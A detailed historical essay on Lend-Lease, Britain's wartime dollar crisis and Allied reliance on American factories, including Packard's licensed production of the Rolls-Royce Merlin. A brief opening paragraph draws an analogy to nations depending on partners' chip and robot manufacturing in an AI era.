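# Lend-Lease and Allied reliance on American factories in the Second World War

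## What Lend-Lease was and who supplied whom

Lend-Lease was the American programme that supplied the countries opposing Germany, Italy and Japan with weapons, food, materials and services, without immediate payment, from March 1941 to September 1945. Its history bears on whether a power with too few factories can rely on a partner's. Britain and the Soviet Union both had large arms industries but could not produce enough themselves, and for four years each filled part of the gap from factories in the United States, under the American government's control.

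People who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask the same question about chip plants, power stations, data centres and robots. The country with the most capable AI systems may not be the one that can build these fastest. Some researchers expect a period in which AI and robots build more robots and factories, so that output grows faster and faster. A country that led in AI but had left construction to its partners would then depend on them, much as Britain depended on the United States.

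### From cash and carry to the end of the war

When war began in September 1939, American law forbade selling arms to any country at war. The Neutrality Act of November 1939 allowed such sales on "cash and carry" terms, which required the buyer to pay at once and ship the goods itself. Britain and France bought arms on those terms until France fell in June 1940, after which Britain continued alone. In September 1940 Britain also received fifty old American destroyers in exchange for bases. By the start of 1941, according to the *First Report Under the Act of March 11, 1941 (Lend-Lease Act)*, Britain had ordered as much as it could expect to have the dollars to pay for.

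President Franklin Roosevelt had already begun to look for a way around the problem of payment. *How Shall Lend-Lease Accounts Be Settled?* (1945), a GI Roundtable pamphlet for American soldiers, traces the programme to his press conference of 17 December 1940, where he argued that continued British resistance mattered to American security. He compared the idea to lending a neighbour a garden hose to fight a house fire and expecting it back afterwards, or a new one if the fire ruined it. On 29 December he told radio listeners that the United States should become the "arsenal of democracy". Isolationists fought the Lend-Lease bill, and according to the FDR Library, so did people who thought it gave the President too much personal power. It passed the House by 260 votes to 165 and the Senate by 60 to 31, and Roosevelt signed it on 11 March 1941.

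Britain and Greece became eligible that same day, China on 6 May and Norway on 4 June. Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June, and Roosevelt declared the Soviet Union eligible on 7 November, some weeks after the first supplies left. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 brought the United States into the war, and American forces now wanted the same weapons as the allies. In January 1942 Roosevelt and the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, declared their countries' munitions a common pool. Monthly aid peaked at $1.63 billion in March 1944, shortly before the Normandy landings. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in August. On 30 August Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, told Congress that the programme had achieved its purpose, and it closed on 20 September.

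### What the Act allowed

The Lend-Lease Act, formally titled "An Act to Promote the Defense of the United States", let the President supply any government whose defence he judged vital to that of the United States. It did not list eligible countries or require recipients to be at war. Edward Stettinius, who ran the programme, recorded in *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1943) that 43 nations were eligible by the end of 1942, though some had received nothing. The *Sixteenth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1944) put the combined share of the British Commonwealth, the Soviet Union and China at 97 per cent of the aid.

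The Lend-Lease Act, reprinted in the *Twentieth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1945), defines a "defense article" broadly, as any weapon, ship or aircraft, any machine or material needed to make or repair one, and any farm or industrial commodity for defence. The Act also allowed the President to pass on designs, plans and prototypes.

Congress kept control of the money. It voted the first $7 billion on 27 March 1941, and by July 1945 its six appropriations to the President came to $30.7 billion. It also allowed the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, to transfer up to about $36 billion worth of goods out of their own budgets, though they transferred far less. The President had to report to Congress at least every ninety days, and he had to consult the head of the Army or the Navy before giving away anything the forces had bought for themselves.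 His powers were temporary, and the House last voted to extend them in March 1945, by 354 to 8.

The Act let the President sell, exchange, lease, lend or transfer title to goods. Title to most goods passed to the recipient before they left the United States, but the United States kept title to ships and leased them for the duration of the war. Even where title passed, the recipient could not give an article to a third country without the President's consent. The master agreement, the contract that set the general terms for each country, also let the United States ask for articles back at the end of the emergency if they had not been "destroyed, lost or consumed" and the President thought them useful.

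Congress deliberately left the terms of repayment open, so recipients got supplies without paying first or knowing what they would owe. They might repay in cash, in kind or in property, or through "any other direct or indirect benefit which the President deems satisfactory". According to Stettinius, this was because nobody in Washington wanted to repeat the unpaid war debts of the First World War. The Soviet master agreement of June 1942 postponed the final terms until both sides knew how much aid there had been. However, its Article VII, which was worded identically in the British agreement, already committed the signatories to seek lower trade barriers.

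### One truck, from request to handover

*Studies of Overseas Supply* (Hall, Wrigley and Scott, 1956) uses British official records to reconstruct how the British Army obtained supplies such as trucks in the summer of 1941.

1. The ministry in London cabled its mission in Washington.
2. The mission's officers talked the request over with the War Department, which would have to buy the trucks, and went further only if supply looked feasible.
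3. The British Supply Council, which sat over the various missions, filed a written requisition with the Division of Defense Aid Reports, the small office that then administered Lend-Lease. The Division checked the request and sent it to the War Department.
4. Roosevelt signed a letter releasing the money.
5. The War Department placed a contract, usually after open tender. Its own flow chart of the process had sixteen stages.
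6. When the trucks were ready or nearly ready, Roosevelt signed a second paper, the transfer directive.
7. The British took the trucks over at an American port and found the ships to carry them.

The Navy Department bought warships and naval aircraft, the Maritime Commission bought merchant ships, the Department of Agriculture bought food, and the Treasury bought metals, chemicals and textiles.

The first four steps and placing the contract generally took about three months, and a factory could not start until then. When Roosevelt was away from Washington, the papers piled up on his desk. Orders for steel moved no faster. The British filed a requisition for a million tons on 19 April 1941. Roosevelt's letter came on 7 May, the Treasury invited bids three days later, and on 4 June it sent a summary of the bids to the Office of Production Management, the agency that set industrial priorities.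 That office began checking whether all the steel was for military use, until others persuaded it that this was not its job. Three months after the Act there was still no Lend-Lease contract for steel. To get the types they needed most, the British placed new cash orders, which they could afford only by cancelling older ones for ordinary steel. Forecasters expected a shortfall of at least a quarter of a million tons by the end of July.

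By the end of 1941 Congress had appropriated $12.9 billion, but the recipients had received little more than $1 billion in goods and services. Part of the gap existed because equipment such as tanks took time to build. But as Hall and colleagues pointed out, American departments had committed only $5.9 billion to suppliers, less than half the money appropriated. The procedure for releasing funds did improve. At the end of August Roosevelt released the last $300 million of the first appropriation in one letter, and for later appropriations he left the signing to Stettinius.

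The British also lost something that no streamlining could restore. As paying customers they had chosen their supplies and dealt with the manufacturers. Under Lend-Lease they had to persuade American officials to approve each request, and the rules barred their missions from dealing with the factories at all. (The Treasury bent the rule. The War and Navy Departments did not.)

After Pearl Harbor, Congress voted the War Department one sum for American and allied needs together, and the Department bought for both in a single programme. A truck became a Lend-Lease truck only when it left a depot or factory for a foreign government. The Munitions Assignments Board, a joint Anglo-American body, decided whose forces received finished weapons. According to the War Department's *International Aid Statistics World War II* (1945), officials usually did not decide who would get a particular tank until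 after it was built. This saved accountants much work, but it also meant that an ally's place in the production programme gave it no claim to any particular vehicle.

Whether American supplies counted as Lend-Lease aid depended on which country's forces used them. The *Sixteenth Report* gives the example of an American bomb dropped on a German gun. The cost was recorded as Lend-Lease aid to the United Kingdom if the aircraft was British, but stayed with the US Army Air Forces if the aircraft was American.

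### How much, and to whom

The most usable figures come from tables by R. G. D. Allen, the statistician of the British Supply Council in Washington, reprinted in H. Duncan Hall's *North American Supply* (1955). By Allen's count, Lend-Lease aid up to August 1945 totalled $43,615 million. The British Commonwealth and Empire received 69 per cent of it, the Soviet Union 24 per cent, and all other countries together about 7 per cent ($2,872 million).

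| Lend-Lease aid, $ million | British Commonwealth and Empire | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 (from March) | 1,082 | 20 |
| 1942 | 4,757 | 1,376 |
| 1943 | 9,031 | 2,436 |
| 1944 | 10,766 | 4,074 |
| 1945 (to August) | 4,437 | 2,764 |
| Total | 30,073 | 10,670 |

Two-thirds of the aid to the British Empire came in 1943 and 1944, and nearly two-thirds of the Soviet aid came in 1944 and 1945. By the end of 1942, with German armies deep inside Russia, the Soviet Union had received 13 per cent of its eventual total. Of the munitions counted as aid to the British Empire, $8.6 billion worth went to the United Kingdom itself and $6.9 billion worth went to the rest of the Commonwealth and to other theatres of war.

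Lend-Lease supplied only part of the American goods that the Allies received. From March 1941 to the end of 1942, eligible countries paid cash for $6.9 billion of American exports and received $6.0 billion under Lend-Lease. Monthly Lend-Lease exports did not overtake cash exports until March 1942.

Other published totals differ, and some are much higher. The *Twentieth Report* gives $42.0 billion to 30 June 1945, about 15 per cent of US war spending to that date. The War Department cites $46.0 billion to 30 September. A later list by country adds up to $48.4 billion, and histories often quote $50.1 billion for the whole programme. Later closing dates explain only a little of the difference, since War Department shipments in the whole second half of 1945 came to $0.6 billion. Late bookkeeping probably explains more. American commanders overseas transferred $3.2 billion in goods and services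 from Army stocks to allied forces, about 70 per cent of it to the Chinese and the French, and delays in their reports made the timing of these transfers uncertain. The later list by country is consistent with this explanation, since about two-thirds of its increase over Allen's total went to countries other than the Soviet Union and those of the British Empire.

A lower figure, $31.4 billion by the end of June 1945, counts only exports. The *Fifteenth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1944) lists what export figures leave out: services, leased ships, goods waiting at the docks, goods for use inside the United States (such as training aircraft) and goods bought in third countries.

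### What the aid consisted of

Finished munitions made up about half of the total, on the classification in the *Twentieth Report*.

| Type of aid, to 30 June 1945 | $ million | Per cent | Largest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions, including ships | 20,692 | 49 | Aircraft and engines (7,511), ships (3,618), tanks (3,543) |
| Industrial materials and products | 8,658 | 21 | Machinery (2,180), metals (2,070) |
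| Food and other farm products | 5,906 | 14 | Food (5,095) |
| Shipping and other services | 4,580 | 11 | Hire of ships and related services (3,268) |
| Petroleum products | 2,185 | 5 | |

The services included $634 million for factories inside the United States, which stayed there.

Allen put the munitions share of aid to the British Commonwealth higher, at 64 per cent. He left petroleum out of the total. The official reports class about $3 billion of radios, engineering gear and other military equipment as industrial products, and he probably counted some of it as munitions. By his figures, munitions made up 32 per cent of the aid in 1941 and food 29 per cent, because American arms plants were still tooling up while American farms had food to send. By 1943 munitions had reached 70 per cent.

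Munitions made up about half of the goods shipped to the United Kingdom and to the Soviet Union each. Food and farm products were a quarter of shipments to the United Kingdom, while machinery, metals and other industrial goods were nearly a third of shipments to the Soviet Union. *North American Supply* argues that the non-military goods did more for British war production than their share of the dollar value suggests, because Britain could get the machine tools nowhere else, and because American food took less shipping than food from any other source except Canada and freed British workers for the arms factories and the forces.

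### Reciprocal aid

The recipients also supplied the United States without payment. Officials called this reciprocal aid, or reverse Lend-Lease, and most of it went to American forces stationed abroad. The *Twentieth Report* put its total value at $5.6 billion by 1 April 1945, including $1.2 billion for fuel, $1.2 billion for airfields, barracks and other installations, and $1.0 billion for transport. The United Kingdom and its colonies gave $3.8 billion, Australia $0.8 billion and India $0.5 billion. The Soviet Union, which was using everything it could make, gave $2.1 million.

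Allen's figure for the Commonwealth alone, up to the Japanese surrender, is $7,567 million, of which the United Kingdom provided $5,667 million. It is higher partly because it covers four more months and partly because of how he converted pounds into dollars. He counted each pound of military stores or ships as $7, to allow for the difference between British and American costs, and each pound of anything else as $4. At $4 to the pound throughout, the same £1,605 million would come to $6.4 billion.

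Allen estimated that the Commonwealth received about four dollars of aid for every dollar it gave. The exchange was much more even relative to the size of the British and American economies, since each country gave between 4 and 5 per cent of its national income in mutual aid. Lend-Lease to the Commonwealth made up about 11 per cent of American war spending, and reciprocal aid to the United States made up nearly 9 per cent of British war spending. These percentages are fair evidence that Britain contributed in proportion to its means, but the four-to-one ratio is a better, though still rough, guide to dependence.

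Some recipients also supplied other Allies. By January 1943 Britain had sent the Soviet Union more than 2,600 tanks and 2,000 aircraft, nearly all made in British factories. By then Canada was giving Britain over a billion dollars' worth of war production without payment. In 1950 the British Chancellor of the Exchequer put the United Kingdom's reciprocal aid at £2,078 million, of which £837 million had gone to countries other than the United States.

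## Paying for foreign factories before Lend-Lease

Until March 1941 Britain had to pay for American arms in gold or dollars, and it could not borrow the dollars. The Johnson Act of 1934 barred loans to governments that had defaulted on their First World War debts, as Britain had, and the Neutrality Act barred loans to governments at war. Britain could not get even ordinary trade credit. In June 1939 a New York bank refused it for a British government order of fire hose.

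That left Britain to pay with exports, gold, and the American shares and bonds that British investors owned. Exports were bound to fall as factories turned to war work, so in practice Britain depended on a fixed stock of gold and securities. *North American Supply* values that stock at $2.8 to $2.9 billion at the outbreak of war, counting only the securities that would sell readily. Britain had spent $7.2 billion in the United States during the First World War.

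### Caution, September 1939 to May 1940

Before the war British planners considered paying for a reserve of arms factories in the United States, but decided against it because they were short of money and feared that American law would cut the factories off just when Britain needed them. The fear was reasonable, since the embargo that took effect on 5 September 1939 held up a pending order for 1,200 aircraft engines until Congress allowed cash and carry two months later. The "carry" rule also cost Britain dollars because it took American ships off the Atlantic routes. By June 1940 Britain had spent $18 million on 42 American ships to replace a fraction of those withdrawn.

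The British Purchasing Commission opened in New York on 7 November 1939 under Arthur Purvis, an industrialist from Montreal. In the previous war, the bank J. P. Morgan had bought for the Allies on commission. This time the governments did their own buying, partly to stop ministries and allies from bidding against each other. The US government also insisted on this. It wanted Britain and France to buy jointly, report every week what they had ordered and meant to order, and disclose how much money they had, even though Britain was paying in full in cash. Purvis dealt mainly with the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, and the trust between them proved useful when the money ran short.

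On 11 September the War Cabinet agreed to hold payments in North America to the bare minimum. It planned to make weapons at home and spend scarce dollars on raw materials and machine tools (the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts). In January 1940 the government expected to spend $720 million in the United States in the first year of war, including $196 million on raw materials and $124 million on machine tools, compared with $78 million on aircraft and engines and $52 million on army equipment.

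There was a good argument for these priorities. Britain hoped to reach an output of about 2,500 aircraft a month, so ordering 2,500 American aircraft would add the equivalent of one month's production. If that order also delayed machine tools bound for British factories, the lost British production might be many times larger. The argument holds as long as the buyer has a couple of years to get its own factories running.

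France had less confidence in its own factories and bought more freely. By the end of 1939 it had ordered about 2,000 American aircraft and over 6,000 engines, and it pressed Britain to join a much larger scheme. In January 1940 a joint mission proposed buying 8,400 airframes, plus engines, for about $1.5 billion, including $509 million for new plant. The British Air Ministry did not believe that American industry could deliver so many in the time available. The two governments settled on 4,600 aircraft for $614 million and approved the scheme on 29 March. At the end of April, before most of those contracts were placed, British munitions orders in the United States totalled only $236 million, 87 per cent of it for the Air Ministry.

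### Dunkirk and the French contracts

Britain had spent cautiously in the United States because it assumed that the Americans would supply nothing more once its money ran out, and that the money had to last through a long war. By the third week of May 1940, with the German army overrunning France, ministers in London no longer believed either, because American opinion had shifted and the war might soon be lost. On 15 May Churchill told Roosevelt that Britain would pay for as long as it could, and that he hoped that afterwards "you will give us the stuff all the same". On 24 May, although Roosevelt had promised nothing, London told Purvis that it had decided to create as much arms capacity in the United States as it could.

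Three weeks later, on 15 June, a telegram warned Purvis that France was about to surrender, and he had to decide what to do about the French orders. Most of the large contracts under the joint programmes had been signed by only one of the two allies. If the French ones lapsed, Britain would lose aircraft it was counting on, and the manufacturers could keep about $200 million that France had paid in advance. The American services and several foreign governments also wanted some of the contracts. Lawyers worked through Sunday on the papers transferring the contracts to Britain. Purvis and his French counterpart, Bloch-Lainé, signed them at three o'clock on Monday morning, five hours before the American Treasury froze French assets.

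Purvis did not know exactly what he had taken on. The French had insisted that Britain take all the contracts or none, and the accountants Price, Waterhouse needed until the end of September to establish the total of $612 million, including $425 million for aircraft and $87 million for machine tools. Elsewhere, *North American Supply* puts the cost at about $800 million, without reconciling the two figures. Some of the equipment suited only the French, because the guns and ammunition were in metric sizes and the machine tools had motors wound for French current.

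Britain had roughly doubled its dollar commitments without receiving any of the French gold that was meant to pay for them. Morgenthau supported a plan to transfer $500 million of it, but the French ambassador refused. Britain repaid French advances mostly into a blocked account in Canada, and stopped repaying them in May 1941. A settlement in 1945 cancelled the remaining debt, and France agreed to refund what Britain had paid into that account.

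### How long the dollars would last

In July 1940 Sir Frederick Phillips of the British Treasury went to Washington with a forecast for the year to June 1941. It covered the whole sterling area, the group of mostly Commonwealth countries that kept their reserves in London.

- The United Kingdom would import $1,892 million from the United States and the rest of the sterling area $280 million. Their exports would earn $620 million, leaving a gap of $1,552 million.
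- Canada would need another $560 million and other foreign countries $220 million.
- Newly mined gold would bring in $480 million, and loans and credits $220 million.
- The remaining drain on British reserves would be $1,632 million.

To meet the forecast drain, Britain had $1,444 million in gold, $108 million in dollars and about $700 million in American securities still to sell. But the Treasury thought it could not safely let the gold and dollars fall below $600 million, because London acted as banker to the whole sterling area. That left $1,652 million, almost exactly the size of the drain. Phillips therefore told Roosevelt that Britain would need massive credit by the middle of 1941.

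The forecast was already out of date. It assumed $1,892 million of British purchases, and by October the estimate for the second year of war had reached $3,976 million. The expected drain had more than doubled, to $3.5 billion by August 1941. British holdings were falling much faster than in the spring:

| Date | Gold and official dollar holdings, $ million | Average monthly fall since previous date |
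|---|---|---|
| End of December 1939 | 2,100 | |
| End of June 1940 | 1,572 | 88 |
| End of September 1940 | 897 | 225 |
| End of December 1940 | 346 | 184 |

Sales of securities brought in more dollars, so the true drain was higher than the table shows. It was $655 million in the first half of 1940, or $109 million a month. On 22 August the Chancellor of the Exchequer warned the government that at the current rate the gold would run out by the end of December. By October the Treasury expected holdings to fall below its $600 million minimum before the end of November.

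Orders made the position worse than the holdings suggest, because Britain had paid for well under half of what it had ordered.

| British munitions orders in the United States, 1 November 1940, $ million | Placed | Paid so far | Still to be placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, engines and accessories | 1,262 | 437 | 2,526 |
| Other munitions, ships and machine tools | 568 | 225 | 630 |
| Capital for plant | 155 | 123 | 50 |
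| Total | 1,985 | 785 | 3,206 |

Britain owed $1.2 billion on existing contracts, more than all its gold and dollars, and wanted to sign contracts for another $3.2 billion. It was expected to pay $665 million for steel, which had to come from America now that Germany controlled most of Europe.

In January 1941 Morgenthau gave Congress a full account of British finances, using a wider definition of assets that included private bank balances and British-owned firms in America. On that basis, Britain had started the war with $4,483 million, taken in $2,030 million and paid out $4,346 million, leaving $2,167 million at the end of 1940.

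| Gold and dollars paid out, September 1939 to December 1940 | $ million |
|---|---|
| British government orders in the United States | 1,380 |
| Other British imports and services from the United States | 902 |
| Withdrawals of capital from Britain | 735 |
| Commonwealth payments outside the United States and Canada | 550 |
| Payments to the United States by the rest of the Commonwealth, except Canada | 483 |
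| Gold paid to Canada | 225 |
| Unexplained | 71 |

Only $660 million of the first item paid for goods that American firms had delivered. Another $570 million went on advance payments and $150 million on plant. The third item arose because foreigners with money in London could still withdraw it in pounds and sell the pounds on the free market, and Britain had no control over the dollars this raised. These sales cost Britain more than all the goods it had received on government orders.

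Outside North America, Britain could often buy on credit. Its overseas deficit with all countries in 1940 and 1941 was $6,540 million. It covered $1,950 million of this with gold and dollars, $1,545 million by selling investments and $460 million with loans. The largest part, $2,585 million, was short-term debt, much of it in pounds that countries such as India agreed to hold in London. Americans had never held pounds in this way. Britain was short of dollars specifically, because the factories it needed were in the one large economy that would not take its currency.

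### The winter standstill

On 15 October 1940 the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, told Morgenthau that "the red light had gone up about finance". For the next five months Britain could place few large new orders. American officials repeatedly told Purvis to go ahead, and Roosevelt announced on 30 October that Britain was asking to order 12,000 more aircraft. But the manufacturers wanted large deposits, and Britain did not have the money.

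Roosevelt's promise of aid in December did not help Britain pay the bills already falling due. Britain had to pay at least $1,005 million before the end of February but had only $574 million in its reserve. On 17 December Roosevelt told reporters that Britain had enough to pay for everything it had ordered. This was broadly true if Britain had many months to sell its assets, but two days later ministers met to discuss how to pay bills due from the 24th.

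Britain avoided default through a series of stopgap measures. An American cruiser collected $150 million of British gold from South Africa in January 1941, and another collected $132 million in March. The Belgian government lent Britain $300 million in gold. The US Army used unspent funds to order some equipment that both countries could use, and the American Treasury let Britain place up to $35 million of new orders a week. British gold and dollar reserves reached their lowest point, $12 million, in April.

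The delay also reduced production, though nobody could say by how much. In the new year, orders worth about $1.2 billion were waiting, many of them follow-on orders for factories that would otherwise turn to other work. A British Embassy minute suggested that six weeks lost then might mean six months lost a year later. This was a guess by people who wanted the money released, and *North American Supply* calls such calculations very theoretical, since Congress was always going to need time to pass the Act.

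### The sale of American Viscose

Lend-Lease paid only for new orders. Congress made the Director of the Budget promise that none of the first $7 billion would go to contracts Britain had already signed, which Purvis valued in February at $1,352 million. Britain kept paying cash for most of these contracts until they ran out, mainly in 1942, so it still needed dollars after the Act passed.

Britain's most valuable unsold assets were British-owned firms in the United States, including insurance companies, a tobacco company and the textile maker American Viscose. The British Treasury valued them at $600 million and the American Treasury at $900 million. They were hard to sell at a fair price because much of their value came from their British parent companies. American Viscose, for example, relied on the patents, trade marks and technical knowledge of its owner, Courtaulds.

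Morgenthau had urged Britain since July 1940 to start selling its American firms. In March 1941, just after Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act, Morgenthau asked for a conspicuous sale before he testified to Congress on the $7 billion appropriation. Within a week Britain agreed to sell American Viscose, owned by Courtaulds, to a syndicate, with the price to be settled later. The sale brought in about $54 million. The British government paid Courtaulds £27 million in compensation, about twice what the sale raised. When Washington pressed for more sales, Churchill complained that this was no time for Britain to be "driven from pillar to post".

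People have disagreed ever since about whether Washington was exploiting British weakness or satisfying Congress. The case for exploitation is that Britain had no other supplier at the time, and American buyers acquired a major company for about half of what the British government thought it owed the owners.

But $54 million was less than 1 per cent of the money before Congress, and at the previous autumn's rate it would have covered about a week's drain. The sum makes more sense as proof to Congress that Britain was not hiding its wealth. Morgenthau later wrote that some of Roosevelt's cabinet had wanted another $2 billion in cash or collateral before any arms moved under Lend-Lease, and that he had argued them out of it. He had an interest in telling the story that way, but British reports from the time partly support him. In February the embassy warned of "bad trouble ahead" and did not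 blame the administration.

Later events also fit this explanation. In April the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, an American government lender, lent $40 million to the British-owned tobacco company Brown and Williamson, which made a sale unnecessary. In July it agreed to lend the British government up to $425 million at 3 per cent, with securities and firms then worth about $500 million as collateral. The owners kept their property. Britain drew $390 million and repaid the loan in 1951. By 1946 the corporation valued the collateral at $895 million, which gives some idea of what a general forced sale would have cost.

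Pressure from Congress seems the better explanation of why Washington demanded the sale, but it does not make the price any fairer. Morgenthau had told Purvis in October that the time to sell securities was six months before the money was needed. By that standard, Britain was about a year late in March.

### The factories that British money built

American firms were reluctant to build arms factories at their own risk because they distrusted Roosevelt's economic policies and feared that the Allies would default again. The Allies therefore had to pay for factories as well as weapons. *Aircraft Plan*, a press report from April 1940, said that the Allied purchasing commission had protested in vain against an American ruling that it must pay part of the cost of expanding aircraft factories. At first the Allies even had to cover the 20 per cent income tax that American firms owed on these payments.

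From the summer of 1940, Britain usually paid for a plant separately from its products and kept ownership of the plant, while the manufacturer built and ran it. This avoided the tax and left Britain with an asset it could sell. By March 1941 Britain had committed well over $200 million to such plants. About $122 million of this went to aircraft production, mostly to engine makers, including Packard, which was to build a British engine.

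*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, puts British and French commitments for aircraft plant at $123.4 million by February 1941. It credits their orders with raising American engine capacity about fourfold, mostly before the United States began its own large programme in June 1940. Allied money also added 6.3 million square feet of floor space at ten leading manufacturers. The industry's total floor space grew from 9.5 million to 25.5 million square feet between January 1939 and January 1941, so the Allies paid for perhaps two-fifths of the growth. According to *North American Supply*, Allied contracts accounted for 40 per cent of American aircraft production before Pearl Harbor.

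These sums were small by later standards, and the American government eventually met almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding and converting the industry. British and French money mattered because it came first. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* judges that it brought peak aircraft production forward by as much as a year, and Morgenthau thought eighteen months. In the autumn of 1940, however, a few manufacturers with profitable British orders were in no hurry to sign American ones. Roosevelt was open about the benefit to the United States. *American Planes*, a newspaper report of his speech that October, says he called the overseas orders "hardheaded self-interest".

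Ownership of the plant passed to the United States in stages. The clearest case is an explosives works at Memphis, Tennessee, which the chemical company DuPont built for a British-owned company at a cost of $25.5 million. DuPont finished it in December 1940 and had the first explosives ready for delivery in January 1941. In May 1941 the Defense Plant Corporation, a US government body, bought it for slightly less than it had cost and leased it back to DuPont. Britain sold two explosives plants in New Jersey to the corporation in 1943 and recovered most of its money. It did worse on aircraft plant, where it recovered or received credit for just over half of its spending, and on tank factories, where it got back little more than $1 million of the about $16 million spent on equipping them.

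After the sale at Memphis, DuPont continued to supply Britain with explosives without interruption. Britain paid cash until its contract ended in January 1942, then received the explosives under Lend-Lease. But after the sale Britain no longer owned the plant, and its share of the output depended on American decisions.

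## Getting a partner's factories to build your designs

A country that paid for an American factory could not always choose whose designs it built. By the summer of 1940 Britain had aircraft and guns that worked well in battle, and the crews, spares and ammunition to go with them, but it could not make enough of them at home. It wanted American firms to build British designs under licence, from British drawings. It got this for the Rolls-Royce Merlin, the engine of its Spitfire and Hurricane fighters, but not for tanks or field guns.

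### Finding a manufacturer for the Merlin

Morgenthau began looking for an American manufacturer for the Merlin engine in May 1940. *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026) traces the search through American military records. Morgenthau first approached K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler. Chrysler's staff examined a Merlin at Wright Field, the US Army Air Corps's engineering centre in Ohio, and on 23 May Keller replied that it would be quicker to design a new engine.

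Ford was more willing at first. By 24 June it had the drawings and had put the cost at $23 million for tools and $43.5 million for 3,000 engines, or $14,500 each before tooling. But Ford called these figures guesses and wanted the government to pay whatever the engines eventually cost. It would guarantee only that the engines matched the drawings. Colonel Oliver Echols, who handled the project at Wright Field, complained that he did not know whether Ford was to build only the 3,000 engines for the United States or another 6,000 for Britain as well. The next day he learned that Ford refused to build for the British at all, and 3,000 engines were too few to justify starting production.

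The refusal itself caused little delay. Packard, a Detroit maker of luxury cars, had said on 24 June that it would take the work, and two days later an official told Ford to hand over the drawings and the sample engine. Ford's British company had no objection to building Merlins, and its Manchester factory produced them from June 1941.

Britain signed its contract with Packard on 3 September 1940, according to the caption of Detroit Public Library's photograph *Man signing contract between the British government and the Packard Motor Car* (1940). Aircraft Production's *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943) gives the first British order as 6,000 engines and says Britain was ready to provide the machine tools and pay for the plant. The Air Corps planned to take another 3,000 engines. The work needed over a million square feet of floor space. Detroit Public Library's *Plan for Packard factory to build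 Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines* puts 553,171 square feet of it in three new factories, and Packard found the rest by squeezing its existing departments together.

The Americans got the design cheaply. George Mead, who advised the government on aircraft production, understood that the United States could use it without paying royalties. He proposed repaying Rolls-Royce only for direct expenses, such as drawings, sample parts and its engineers' time.

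### Redrawing the engine

Packard had to redraw all the British drawings before its machinists could use them. Rolls-Royce used first-angle projection, which puts the view of a part's left side to the right of the front view. American firms used third-angle projection, which puts it on the left, so a machinist used to one system could misread the other and make a part the wrong way round. While it made the new drawings, Packard stamped the prints it had received from Ford with a warning not to use them for production.

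Packard first planned to keep British Whitworth screw threads only on the highly stressed parts of its Merlin engines. It later kept British standards for all the engine's fasteners so that parts would be interchangeable with those of British-built Merlins. American accessories still had American threads.

The popular story about the redrawing concerns tolerances, the permitted errors in a part's dimensions. According to The Livingston Post's *Packard and Rolls Royce join forces in the Arsenal of Democracy*, Rolls-Royce's fitters filed and bent parts until they fitted. Packard therefore had to tighten the tolerances on nearly all 14,000 parts before it could use an assembly line. Stanley Hooker, a Rolls-Royce engineer, told a related story about Ford in Britain. As Ford Authority's *Ford once redesigned and built rolls royce airplane engines* (2023) retells it, Ford's engineers looked at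 the drawings and said "we can't build an engine to those tolerances".

The evidence for Packard is weaker. Packard did replace Rolls-Royce's way of writing limits on drawings with its own, which let any dimension without a stated limit vary by a hundredth of an inch either way. But the agreed specification kept the pistons within Rolls-Royce's limits. In the letters of 1940 and 1941 that McCutcheon summarises, the engineers argue at length about pumps, threads and spark plugs but never mention a general tightening of limits.

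The British and Americans argued most about the equipment bolted to the engine, since each government wanted its own. Packard's head of engineering, Jesse Vincent, often solved this with an adapter that fitted the Rolls-Royce mounting and took an American generator or pump. A British user could remove the adapter and fit British equipment. Ignition was harder to settle. The Air Corps wanted its own high-voltage system for cold-weather starts, while the Rolls-Royce engineers wanted to keep theirs because their performance figures and supply of spares depended on it. American officials also hoped to buy spark plugs for $1 each instead of $5. Vincent finally worded the specification loosely enough that each government could approve its own ignition equipment.

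Rolls-Royce sent engineers to Detroit at the start of August 1940, and the British Purchasing Commission expected to accept their advice on all engineering matters, which saved Packard from referring every question to London. The arrangement also gave Packard a stronger two-piece cylinder block that Rolls-Royce had tested for more than 2,000 hours on the bench and 700 in the air. Rolls-Royce had not yet introduced the block in its own factories because doing so would disrupt wartime production. Packard had no production to disrupt, so it tooled up for the new block from the start.

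### From contract to useful volume

In March 1941 Wright Field expected production to start in September and peak at 40 engines a day in August 1942. McCutcheon reproduces Wright Field's list of likely causes of delay. Machine tools and gauges were late, and Packard needed special tooling for foreign standards. The first drawings had been wrong or out of date, and the firm was still building an organisation to make a product new to it. The British also kept changing the design, and Packard received 900 changes in February alone.

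The first Packard-built engine ran that May for six and a half minutes before testers shut it down because the blades of its supercharger (the pump that forces air into the engine) had begun to rub. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Packard V-1650 Merlin*, Packard demonstrated its first two completed engines on 2 August 1941, eleven months after the contract. A third engine completed the Air Corps's 150-hour test that autumn, but inspectors then found three cracked pistons and several other parts that needed redesign.

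High-volume production took longer. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Statistics of All the Aero Engines of Packard* includes British ministry figures for the versions Packard built for Britain, but only up to November 1943. Later output has to be calculated by subtraction. Packard built 55,873 Merlins in all, and the American versions with known totals add up to 16,482, which leaves about 39,000 British ones. The last row of the table assumes production stopped in August 1945.

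| Packard engines of British versions | Number | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August 1941 to February 1943 | 6,240 | 328 |
| March to November 1943 | 7,168 | 796 |
| December 1943 to August 1945 (estimate) | 26,000 | 1,240 |

Packard started more slowly than the first average suggests. At the end of March 1942, the highest Packard engine number in the letters that McCutcheon summarises was 394. That series may have counted only American engines. If so, and if Packard was building two British engines for each American one as planned, it had made about 1,200 engines in eight months. It would then have needed to make about 500 a month for Britain alone over the next eleven months to reach the ministry's total. On this rough estimate, Packard began producing useful volume around the spring of 1942, 18 to 20 months after the contract. It is hard to see how it could have been a large supplier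 before 1942. Two-thirds of the British engines came after November 1943.

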